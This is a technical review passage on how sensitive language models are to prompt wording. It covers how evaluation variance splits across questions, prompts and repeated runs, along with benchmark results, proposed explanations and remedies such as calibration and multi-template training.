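The variance within questions is 89% of the total. A tester who attributes all of this within-question variance to the prompt would call the model extremely sensitive, although it scores 75% with every prompt.

The same table could come from a model that is insensitive to the prompt. Suppose it always answers Question 1 correctly and has a two-thirds chance on each of the others, whatever the wording. The three-part formula then gives 0.0208 for question difficulty, zero for the prompt and 0.1667 for repeated runs. Only running each prompt more than once would distinguish this model from one whose answers depend on the wording.

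### How many runs are enough

Averaging $R$ runs per prompt reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. The variance that remains is the variance between runs of the same prompt divided by $R$. With two runs per prompt, about half of the random variation still looks like an effect of the prompt.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the apparent prompt share with a baseline of $1/R$, where $R$ is the number of answers per paraphrase. They collected 12 answers to each trivia question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With two paraphrases and six answers per paraphrase, the prompt share was 34% for the original model and 38% for the chat version, against a baseline of 17%. With six paraphrases and two answers per paraphrase, the shares were 53% and 54%, against a baseline of 50%.

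They conclude that chat training made the model more sensitive to wording. But their formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a question whose 12 answers all agree gets a prompt share of 50%. If the reported shares are averages over questions, such questions would push the first pair of figures above the baseline even if the prompt had no effect. They would also raise the chat version's share more if its answers all agree more often.

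A tester can instead estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on competition mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated variance between questions was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't help, because the same bias affects each of them.

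The software around a model can also change the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared a model judge called directly with the same judge run inside an agent program. Inside the program, the judge's verdicts on identical prompts were much less consistent, so the measured effect of rewording was smaller.

### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta apply the two-part split to eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The October 2026 version covers 15 kinds of edit on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA.

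| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Words | Typos, missing function words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording |

Some of these edits are heavier than those in the studies of random typos described earlier. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, while those studies mostly used a rate of about 10%.

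GPT-5 checked whether the edits preserved meaning in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of edit. It found five that changed or removed information needed for the answer, so 99.8% passed. For example, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could obscure the relation between two quantities.

Three experts also labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, so the experts probably rejected most of the edits in the other 6%. The true success rate may therefore be closer to 94%, and damaged questions could explain some of the loss from word-level edits.

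For each model, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful edit in each of the four groups and averaged the losses. The last column below shows the average loss over all 15 edits, calculated from their detailed results.

| Loss in points | Average of the largest loss in each group | Average over all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.23 | 2.6 |
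| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.45 | 4.7 |

The first column is an average of maximums, so, like the spread, it can rise but not fall as testers add edits. The choice of column matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, which looks more than twice as fragile as GPT-5 in the first column but only slightly more fragile in the second. Quotation marks and the persona account for about half of Llama's total loss, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised its score.

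The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches Llama 3.1 8B's result with quotation marks around the prompt. The model's average accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of half its correct answers. When the prompt also contained solved examples, accuracy with the same edit fell to 10.7%, far below chance. Many of the replies must have lacked a valid answer, so the low score is partly due to the kind of scoring problem described in the previous section.

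*perturber* (2026) gives the benchmark's largest loss as 12%, a figure evidently taken from an earlier version. It presents a tool with 68 precisely defined edits, so that different studies can apply the same ones. At present, two studies may both report a loss from "typos" after damaging very different numbers of words.

GPT-5's losses are unlikely to be mainly random. Its scores on the three padded versions were within a point of its original score, which suggests that its average accuracy is stable from run to run. Every other edit lowered its score by 3.6 to 9.3 points. But the effect varied widely between tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest word-level loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points. Romanou and colleagues expect GPT-5 to do better with more reasoning.

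Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but only slightly more robust. On three of the most harmful word-level edits, it lost 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without it.

Edits to programming problems lowered scores much more. When Romanou and colleagues altered words in HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the errors into their code, for example writing "numbe r" instead of "number", which stops a program from running. A variable's exact spelling matters in code, so these edits test something different from typos in ordinary text.

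### Changed rankings and the brittleness score

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours counts as a change, even though it leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. The average correlation ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Romanou and colleagues didn't repeat the original test, so it is unclear how often the ranking would change without an edit.

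They summarise each model's sensitivity in a brittleness score. If $V_{mb}$ is the total variance of model $m$'s results on test $b$, and $P_{mb}$ is the part within questions, the score is

$$\Pi_m=\frac{\sum_bP_{mb}}{\sum_bV_{mb}}.$$

The score was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. For a model with 78% accuracy on every test, a score of one quarter means that two random versions of a question give different results about 9% of the time. For a model with 65% accuracy and a score of one half, they differ about 24% of the time.

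Each version ran only once, so these figures may include random variation and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt. Claude ran at temperature zero, which should reduce that variation but may not eliminate it. The scores also depend on which edits were made, so they are useful for comparing models within *Brittlebench* but don't measure a fixed property of a model.

Guessing can also raise the brittleness score. With 16 versions of each question, a model that guessed independently every time would have a score of about 94%. This may help explain why more than half of the variance on GPQA was within questions. Romanou and colleagues' explanation is that many models already have similar abilities on this test and differ mainly in robustness. That seems less likely for the smaller models, for which GPQA is very hard.

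### Studies that repeat the same prompt

Wang measured random variation directly, using about 1,000 answers from each model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The analysis compares pairs of models on the same questions. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the effect of question difficulty largely cancels out, and the difference in their scores depends more on chance.

In these comparisons, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated runs. Because variance is the square of standard error, repeated runs typically accounted for more than 80% of the variance. In a comparison of two models during training on software repair tasks, the ratio of the two standard errors was about one sixth, so repeated runs accounted for about 97%.

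Chance explains a smaller share of the variance in a single model's score, because differences in question difficulty don't cancel out. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that stable differences between programming problems accounted for 59–95% of the variance, depending on the model, leaving 5–41% for differences between repeated runs.

The sources of variance also depend on temperature. On a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that the variance came mainly from repeated runs at a temperature of 0.8 and mainly from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

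When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, the same uncertainty can appear as sampling noise in one study and prompt sensitivity in another, depending on the temperature. At a high temperature, the model will switch between the answers even if the prompt stays the same. At temperature zero, it should always give the same answer until a small edit to the prompt makes the other more probable.

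Messing varied the prompt and ran each version more than once. One experiment used 200 MMLU questions, four equivalent prompts, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. In another, three model judges used five versions of a prompt to rate whether replies to dangerous requests were safe.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They sent every model the same ten prompts, 100 times each. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

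| Share of variance | Prompt | Repeated runs | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, average MMLU score | 2.7% | Under 1% | Questions, about 80% |
| Messing, average safety rating | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Choice of judge, 43.8% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 36.4% | 10.6% | Choice of model, 40.9% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 4.2% | 33.7% | Choice of model, 51.3% |

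The 2.7% for MMLU may seem to contradict the brittleness scores of around one half, but the two figures measure different things. *Brittlebench* splits the variance of single answers, while Messing splits the variance of an average over the whole test. For one model at one temperature, with $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $R$ runs, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

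The second term covers prompts that raise or lower accuracy on the whole test. The third covers prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others, as in the four-question table. Such effects shrink when a tester averages over several prompts. If these effects and question difficulty each made up half the variance of single answers, the effects would make up only 20% of the variance of an average over four prompts.

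Messing's four prompts were also deliberately similar, with the same answer format and scoring, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across them. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies, so Messing excluded it. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share attributed to prompt choice from 2.7% to 70%, so one faulty template can determine the result of the analysis.

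In the safety ratings, the average effect of wording across all the judges accounted for under 0.5% of the variance. Another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same change of wording, so someone who uses a single judge could see a larger effect than the table suggests.

These results can help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. Using three prompts and three judges, with one run each, would reduce the standard error of the safety score by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge. Using all five prompts and running everything eight times would reduce it by only another 5% and cost about 13 times as much. Repeated runs make such an average only slightly more precise, but testers need them to find out why an individual answer changed.

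Most of the 36.4% for originality comes from changes in strategy rather than prompt sensitivity in the usual sense. Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy, such as telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The four smaller changes, including a rewording and random spelling errors, gave about the same originality as the basic prompt.

The 10.6% for repeated runs probably understates how much individual ideas vary in originality. Each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a reply, about 48, and averaging removes much of the random variation. The number of ideas is not averaged this way, which may be one reason repeated runs had a larger share of the variation in that measure.

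Wording can still matter more than chance for some kinds of behaviour, as in the sycophancy tests of July 2026 described earlier.

### How sensitive the newest models are

*Brittlebench* covers many kinds of edit, but the newest models it evaluates date from the second half of 2025. The evidence on 2026 models comes from narrower tests.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a large prompt effect in GPT-5.4. On five legal classification tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% with a standard prompt that included solved examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87%. On one task where about half of the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the standard prompt and 45.5% of the time with a simpler one.

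This shift is too large to be sampling noise, and it resembles the bias towards one label that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. But removing solved examples changes the information in a prompt as well as its form, so the shift doesn't show that GPT-5.4's answers would change as much with a new separator or a paraphrase.

Typos also affected GPT-5.4 unevenly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that, without reasoning, neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 16 points on questions of physical common sense and by 11 on yes/no questions about a passage. Swapped letters lowered the same scores by 7 points and 1 point. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the 1-point drop is a difference of one question.

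Claude Opus 5 was fairly stable in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a test of scientific problem-solving over several turns. Changes to variables and symbols lowered its scores by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The benchmark also includes edits that leave out a condition or add a false premise, but these change the problem, so they don't measure prompt sensitivity.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable effect of paraphrasing on how often four models put one subject's protection first in difficult decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models approved 262 of the rewrites. The result is about overall rates, so individual decisions may still have changed in both directions.

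The newest models with published results appear to be those in *AlienBench* (2026), which asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to invent an alien creature. Judges scored the creatures for novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 with the original and between 2.13 and 5.07 with the rewordings.

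The ranking changed too. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with the original prompt but third, behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, when the prompt said to "envision" a creature on an alien world. Each model wrote only ten replies per rewording, so sampling noise may explain some of these differences. Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. One said the creature had evolved on the planet, and another asked how it lived.

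These results show that wording may still affect creative work by models of late 2026, but they provide little evidence of how it affects factual answers or reasoning. To measure that effect, a tester would need to give the newest models many equivalent versions of questions with definite answers and run each version several times.

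## Explanations and remedies

Several papers try to explain prompt sensitivity in general rather than the effect of one kind of edit. Some look at how familiar or clear a prompt is, and others at what happens inside the model when it processes two versions of the same prompt.

### Familiar wording

A model might simply do better with wording that resembles its training text. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, first tried to test this directly by searching the training data of Meta's OPT for their prompts. Only 9 of 108 prompts for one task appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity as a substitute. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) gives the usual definition, the exponential of the average negative log probability. For a text of $L$ tokens,

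$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr).$$

The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one quarter and 2 if it gives every token one half, so a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model.

Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts for each task, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back, which produced 94 to 178 prompts per task. They averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs and compared the average with accuracy. The table shows the correlations for the two largest models, both now obsolete. A negative correlation means that accuracy tended to be higher with lower-perplexity prompts, which supports the hypothesis.

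| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive or not | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Across the four models tested, 23 of 28 correlations between perplexity and accuracy were negative, and 12 of those remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Lower perplexity does tend to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of the relationship varies so much that perplexity does not reliably predict accuracy on a new task.

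On AG News, the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" scored 40.9%, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" scored 71.2%. Familiarity may not be the cause of this gap, because the second prompt also makes it clearer that the model should choose from the list of labels.

Choosing the prompts with the lowest perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. This method needs no labelled data, only a sample of inputs and access to the model's token probabilities. Cao and colleagues later failed to find the worst wording of a single request using perplexity, which is consistent with this result because a template that is better on average can still be worse on many inputs.

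### Stability as a sign of accuracy

Another idea is that a good prompt makes the model less easily swayed by details of the input. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered each input $n$ times and counted how often the most common answer appeared among all $n+1$ versions. If that count is $f$, the sensitivity is

$$s=1-\frac{f}{n+1}.$$

If eight of ten answers agree, the sensitivity $s$ is 0.2. Average sensitivity and average accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 across six models and several kinds of prompt. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych therefore suggest using sensitivity to estimate accuracy when no labels are available.

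The correlation probably overstates how well this would work for choosing a prompt. It pools strong and weak models, and two of the prompts contained the correct answer, which makes a model both accurate and stable. The software also picked tokens at random, and this sampling noise may have contributed to the stronger result, since the correlation was −0.55 with greedy decoding.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12,000 instructions with 11 versions each. A model judge scored the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had smaller standard deviations, and a linear fit explained 70% of the variance.

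The measure produces part of the pattern that Xie and colleagues call a scaling law. Scores can't exceed 100, so an instruction that averages 98 has little room to vary. One very bad reply also both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. Some of the edits added ambiguity or irrelevant background, which can make a task harder.

In one study, the instructions with high scores that varied little contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". A program that added such wording to other prompts reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. Some of this gain comes from supplying missing information. For example, "validate function parameters" is less ambiguous than "check the inputs", which could refer to data types or to logical validity.

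### Distances between internal representations

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function. Its input is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at some layer, and its output is the log probability of a particular next token, usually the correct answer $y$. Suppose that $h_0$ and $h_1$ represent two equivalent prompts. If they are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in output with a straight line:

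$$\ln P(y\mid h_1)-\ln P(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\ln P(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly the output changes with each number in the representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

$$|\ln P(y\mid h_1)-\ln P(y\mid h_0)|\;\le\;\|\nabla_h\ln P(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

With a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 40, the limit is 2, so the answer's probability can change by a factor of at most about 7. The change reaches this limit only if the two representations differ in exactly the direction that affects the answer most.

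Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into twelve templates and ran them on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit on how much the outputs could differ from rising. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together in most of its layers. Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to language models pushing equivalent prompts apart, which leaves nothing to keep the outputs equal.

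The inequality allows large changes but doesn't show that they occur. It also relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The contrast with the image classifier is doubtful too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which makes 2 the largest possible distance, but they can't have done the same for the language models, because 70 exceeds that limit. If all the numbers in a representation grow from layer to layer, the distance between two prompts grows too, even if they stay equally similar.

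Researchers tested whether the distance between two prompts' representations causes sensitivity by replacing one representation with the other partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, making the replacement a quarter of the way through reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and making it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73.

That result is less informative than it looks. Copying the model's complete state would have made the outputs identical, because the remaining calculation would be the same. Copying part of the state should therefore reduce the difference whatever its cause, and copying it later leaves fewer layers in which the outputs can diverge again.

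The theory makes a testable prediction about which edits are risky. Typos usually moved the representation furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. This fits the evidence that typos do more harm than rewording. The paper contradicts itself on whether shifting token positions moves the representation more than substituting synonyms. The main text reports that it does, but the appendix reports the opposite.

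Liu and Chu also report that models with a lower limit tend to have a lower PromptSensiScore, the measure by Zhuo and colleagues. The evidence is thin because they found this only within model families and tested only two or three models from each.

### Combinations of words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* divides a model's output into the effects of groups of words. The output is a score $v$, the log odds of the correct answer. To find the joint effect of a group $S$, the method hides words in every possible combination and calculates

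$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. The paper's example is "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the score is 3.0 with both words, 0.5 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The joint effect is $3.0-0.5-0.4+0.1=2.2$, the part of the score that neither word produces alone.

The researchers calculated these effects under five templates that differed in details such as casing and separators. For each group of words with a substantial effect, they divided the change between two templates by the average size of the effect. This gives 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The averages for 50 open models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Most effects were unstable even when the model gave the same answer under both templates.

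Combinations of many words were less stable than combinations of few words. This may be partly due to arithmetic, because the formula for a group of $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores. If each score shifts independently by a typical amount, the total typically shifts by $2^{k/2}$ times that amount, which is 32 times for ten words. Small shifts in the scores could therefore make combinations of many words look unstable even if the model doesn't process them in a particularly fragile way.

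Greater stability was associated with instruction tuning, larger size, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. A mixture of experts instead sends each token through only some parts of the model. The researchers suggest that a small change in the prompt may send tokens to different parts, though the comparison between models doesn't test this directly. A single solved example brought most of the benefit of adding examples.

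All four factors mainly stabilised the simple combinations, which were already the most stable. The analysis requires a lot of computation, since a text of 10 words has 1,024 masked versions and a text of 20 has more than a million. Researchers can reduce the computation by grouping words or ignoring unimportant ones.

### Weak and competing task signals

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for the parts of a model that identify the task. They studied attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text. When they converted the heads' outputs into words, some of those words named the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B produced "cities" both for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that gave only examples, such as "Korea: Seoul".

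Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. The heads were more active on prompts that led to correct answers. For prompts that had failed, Yang, Li and colleagues then replaced the heads' outputs with a strengthened average of their outputs on successful prompts. This corrected some answers, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that the heads' activity affects whether the model answers correctly.

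Some prompts activated the wrong task in the model. One gave the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and ended with "Bluesmobile". The intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". A person might also misread the pattern, because a missile's maker and its country are easy to confuse.

These heads explain only part of the model's behaviour. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The main tasks could all be named in a word or two, so it is unclear whether more abstract tasks work the same way.

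### What the explanations can predict

Perplexity and stability can help a developer choose between prompts when there are no labelled answers. Both measures rely on averages, and the stability test requires running the model many times. The study of word combinations can suggest which kinds of model will be steadier, but calculating its score requires the correct answer, so a user can't use it to check whether a model's answer to a new question is reliable.

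No explanation yet reliably predicts which wording of a particular request will fail. The distance between representations can be measured without an answer key, but Fu and Barez's results suggest that it is only a weak warning sign. The activity of task heads might also help, though nobody seems to have used it to predict failures on new prompts.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can reduce prompt sensitivity without fully explaining it, either by changing how they use the model or by training it further.

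| Remedy | How it works | Cost and requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Adds technical terms and explicit directions | At least one extra model call per prompt |
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average score over many inputs | Almost no extra computation; needs label probabilities |
| Template ensemble | Averages label probabilities over several templates | One run per template; needs label probabilities |
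| Majority vote | Takes the most common answer over several templates | One run per template |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers that change when the input is altered | One run per altered input; needs token probabilities |
| Training on many templates | Presents each training example in several phrasings | Multiplies training steps by the number of templates |
| Consistency penalty | Penalises different outputs for equivalent phrasings | Extra training steps and comparisons between all pairs of phrasings |
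| Representation alignment | Pulls the representations of equivalent phrasings together | Extra training steps and specially arranged batches |
| Gradient merging | Stops the phrasings' training signals from cancelling out | Extra training steps and memory for one gradient per template |

Batch calibration corrects a model's bias towards certain labels, as contextual calibration and PriDe do, but it estimates the bias from a batch of $B$ real, unlabelled inputs:

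$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_y\Bigl(\ln P(y\mid x_i)-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(y\mid x_b)\Bigr).$$

The method assumes that the labels are about equally common, and it can do harm when they aren't.

Suppose that 90 of 100 messages are ordinary and 10 are spam, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% each time. The average log probability is much higher for "ordinary" than for "spam". After the correction, a new message is labelled ordinary only if the model gives that label a probability above 91%, so a message rated 90% likely to be ordinary would be labelled spam.

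A template ensemble, which Voronov and colleagues proposed, averages the probabilities from $N$ templates and picks the label with the highest result:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(y\mid x,\text{template }j).$$

When an ensemble averages probabilities across prompt templates, one bad template can make its answer wrong. For example, if there are two possible labels and three templates assign the correct one probabilities of 60%, 60% and 5%, the average is about 42% and the ensemble picks the wrong label. A majority vote would pick the correct label, because two of the three templates give it more than 50%.

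### A comparison on 52 tasks

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten formats per task. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. The training methods used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

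Batch calibration worked best of the methods that don't require training. It raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in six. Template ensembles reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, apparently because of single bad templates.

Training on varied formats gave by far the highest accuracy, unsurprisingly, since it was the only one of these methods that used labelled examples. But it reduced the spread in only one model, increased it in another and made no significant difference in six. Adding a consistency penalty gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than training on varied formats alone.

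Seleznyov and colleagues then removed examples until one label made up 90% of each dataset. Accuracy is misleading on such data because always choosing the common label would score 90%. They therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which treats the labels symmetrically. The table lists each method's average rank by this coefficient, where 1 is best.

| Method | Original data | One label at 90% |
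|---|---|---|
| Training on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch calibration went from slightly better than the ordinary prompt to worse, so a developer who doesn't know how common each label is should be careful with it.

The trained models performed well on new combinations of format parts they had seen in training. But when the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt. Most of the gain from training evidently came from learning the tasks themselves.

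The scoring method also mattered. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was 16 points when the written answer had to match the expected one exactly, but about 1.5 points under probability ranking. This is the reverse of Hua and colleagues' result, in which probability ranking looked unstable. Here the prompt contained two solved examples, which probably led the model to put its answer in the position being scored. Probability ranking can therefore be stable if the prompt makes the answer the natural next token.

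The researchers also tried ten of the tasks on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two much stronger models from spring 2025. A user can't apply batch calibration without access to all the probabilities, so the researchers tested a majority vote over templates instead.

| Average over ten tasks | Accuracy | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
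| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 |

The stronger models were much less sensitive to format, though the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task but hardly changed accuracy. A developer would be paying for several runs per question mainly to avoid a format that happens to work badly. All the tasks had short answers from a fixed list, so the results may not apply to longer replies.

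### Training for consistent answers

Sadrieh compared the training methods in more detail by training four models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different kinds of task. He trained all the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, but used LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. The main score was the overlap between the model's reply and the expected answer.

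The simplest approach is to train on more templates without changing anything else. Of the three arrangements tested, mixing the templates at random gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. It raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one template. Adding more templates helped further, but with diminishing returns. The model's answers to individual questions were still no steadier than with most other methods.

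Choosing the single best template for training was a poor substitute. The two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

The consistency penalty compares the model's output probabilities for each pair of phrasings. If $p$ and $q$ are the average distributions over answer tokens and $m$ is halfway between them, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\overline{\text{JS}},\qquad \text{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

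KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS is 0 when the outputs are identical, the bar denotes the average over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the Llama models' outputs more alike on familiar tasks, but not on new ones. Training with the penalty gave the best results of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template.

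Representation alignment works on the model's internal numbers instead of its outputs. For a training example with representation $h$, the method takes another phrasing of the same example, $h^+$, and phrasings of a different example, $h^-$. It then minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the similarity in direction between two representations and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when phrasings of the same example are much more alike than different examples.

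The original method applies its loss to the representation at the last token of the answer. Sadrieh found that this aligned the phrasings there but not at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. When he applied the loss at the end of the prompt instead, the phrasings aligned well there, but neither accuracy nor consistency improved. This is some evidence against Liu and Chu's theory, which implies that bringing the representations of equivalent prompts closer together should reduce sensitivity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the loss also pushes different examples apart, which alone could improve the measured alignment.

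### Conflicting training signals

Sadrieh attributes the limits of multi-template training to interference between the phrasings. The gradient determines whether training increases or decreases each parameter, and he calculated it separately for each phrasing of the same examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about 20%.

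The 57% of parameters with a conflict is less alarming than it sounds, because one phrasing that disagrees with all the others is enough to count. The training datasets had about five usable templates each, and if five phrasings pushed every parameter up or down at random, about 94% of the parameters would show a conflict. The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, possibly because those layers deal more with surface wording.

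He tried two ways of merging the gradients. The main one, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with the same sign as the total.

If three phrasings give a parameter the values 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, ordinary training uses their average, 0.2. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.2 and uses the average of the other two, 0.4. The other method, Prompt-DARE, is similar but drops values at random in the first step.

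In the two small models, both methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question. The smaller Qwen model also became the most accurate, while the smaller Llama model lost some accuracy. Scores under the worst template hardly improved.

Some of the lower variance may come from answers that are consistently wrong. Sadrieh's measure leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under every template. If training makes the model always get a question wrong that it used to sometimes answer correctly, the question drops out and the measured variance can fall. For four of six difficult questions in a sample, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

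The advantage disappeared in the two larger models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, whose added parameters may not line up in a way that lets the software merge them one by one. But he used LoRA only on the larger models, so their size could be the cause instead. Training a small model with LoRA would help separate the two explanations.

Merging also requires memory for a separate gradient from each template. For a model with a billion parameters stored in two bytes each, using five templates raises gradient memory from 2 to 10 gigabytes, though the memory can be split across several chips. A full training run with many templates took six to ten hours, on one high-end chip for the small models and four for the large ones. Unlike voting, merging requires no extra computation when the trained model answers questions.
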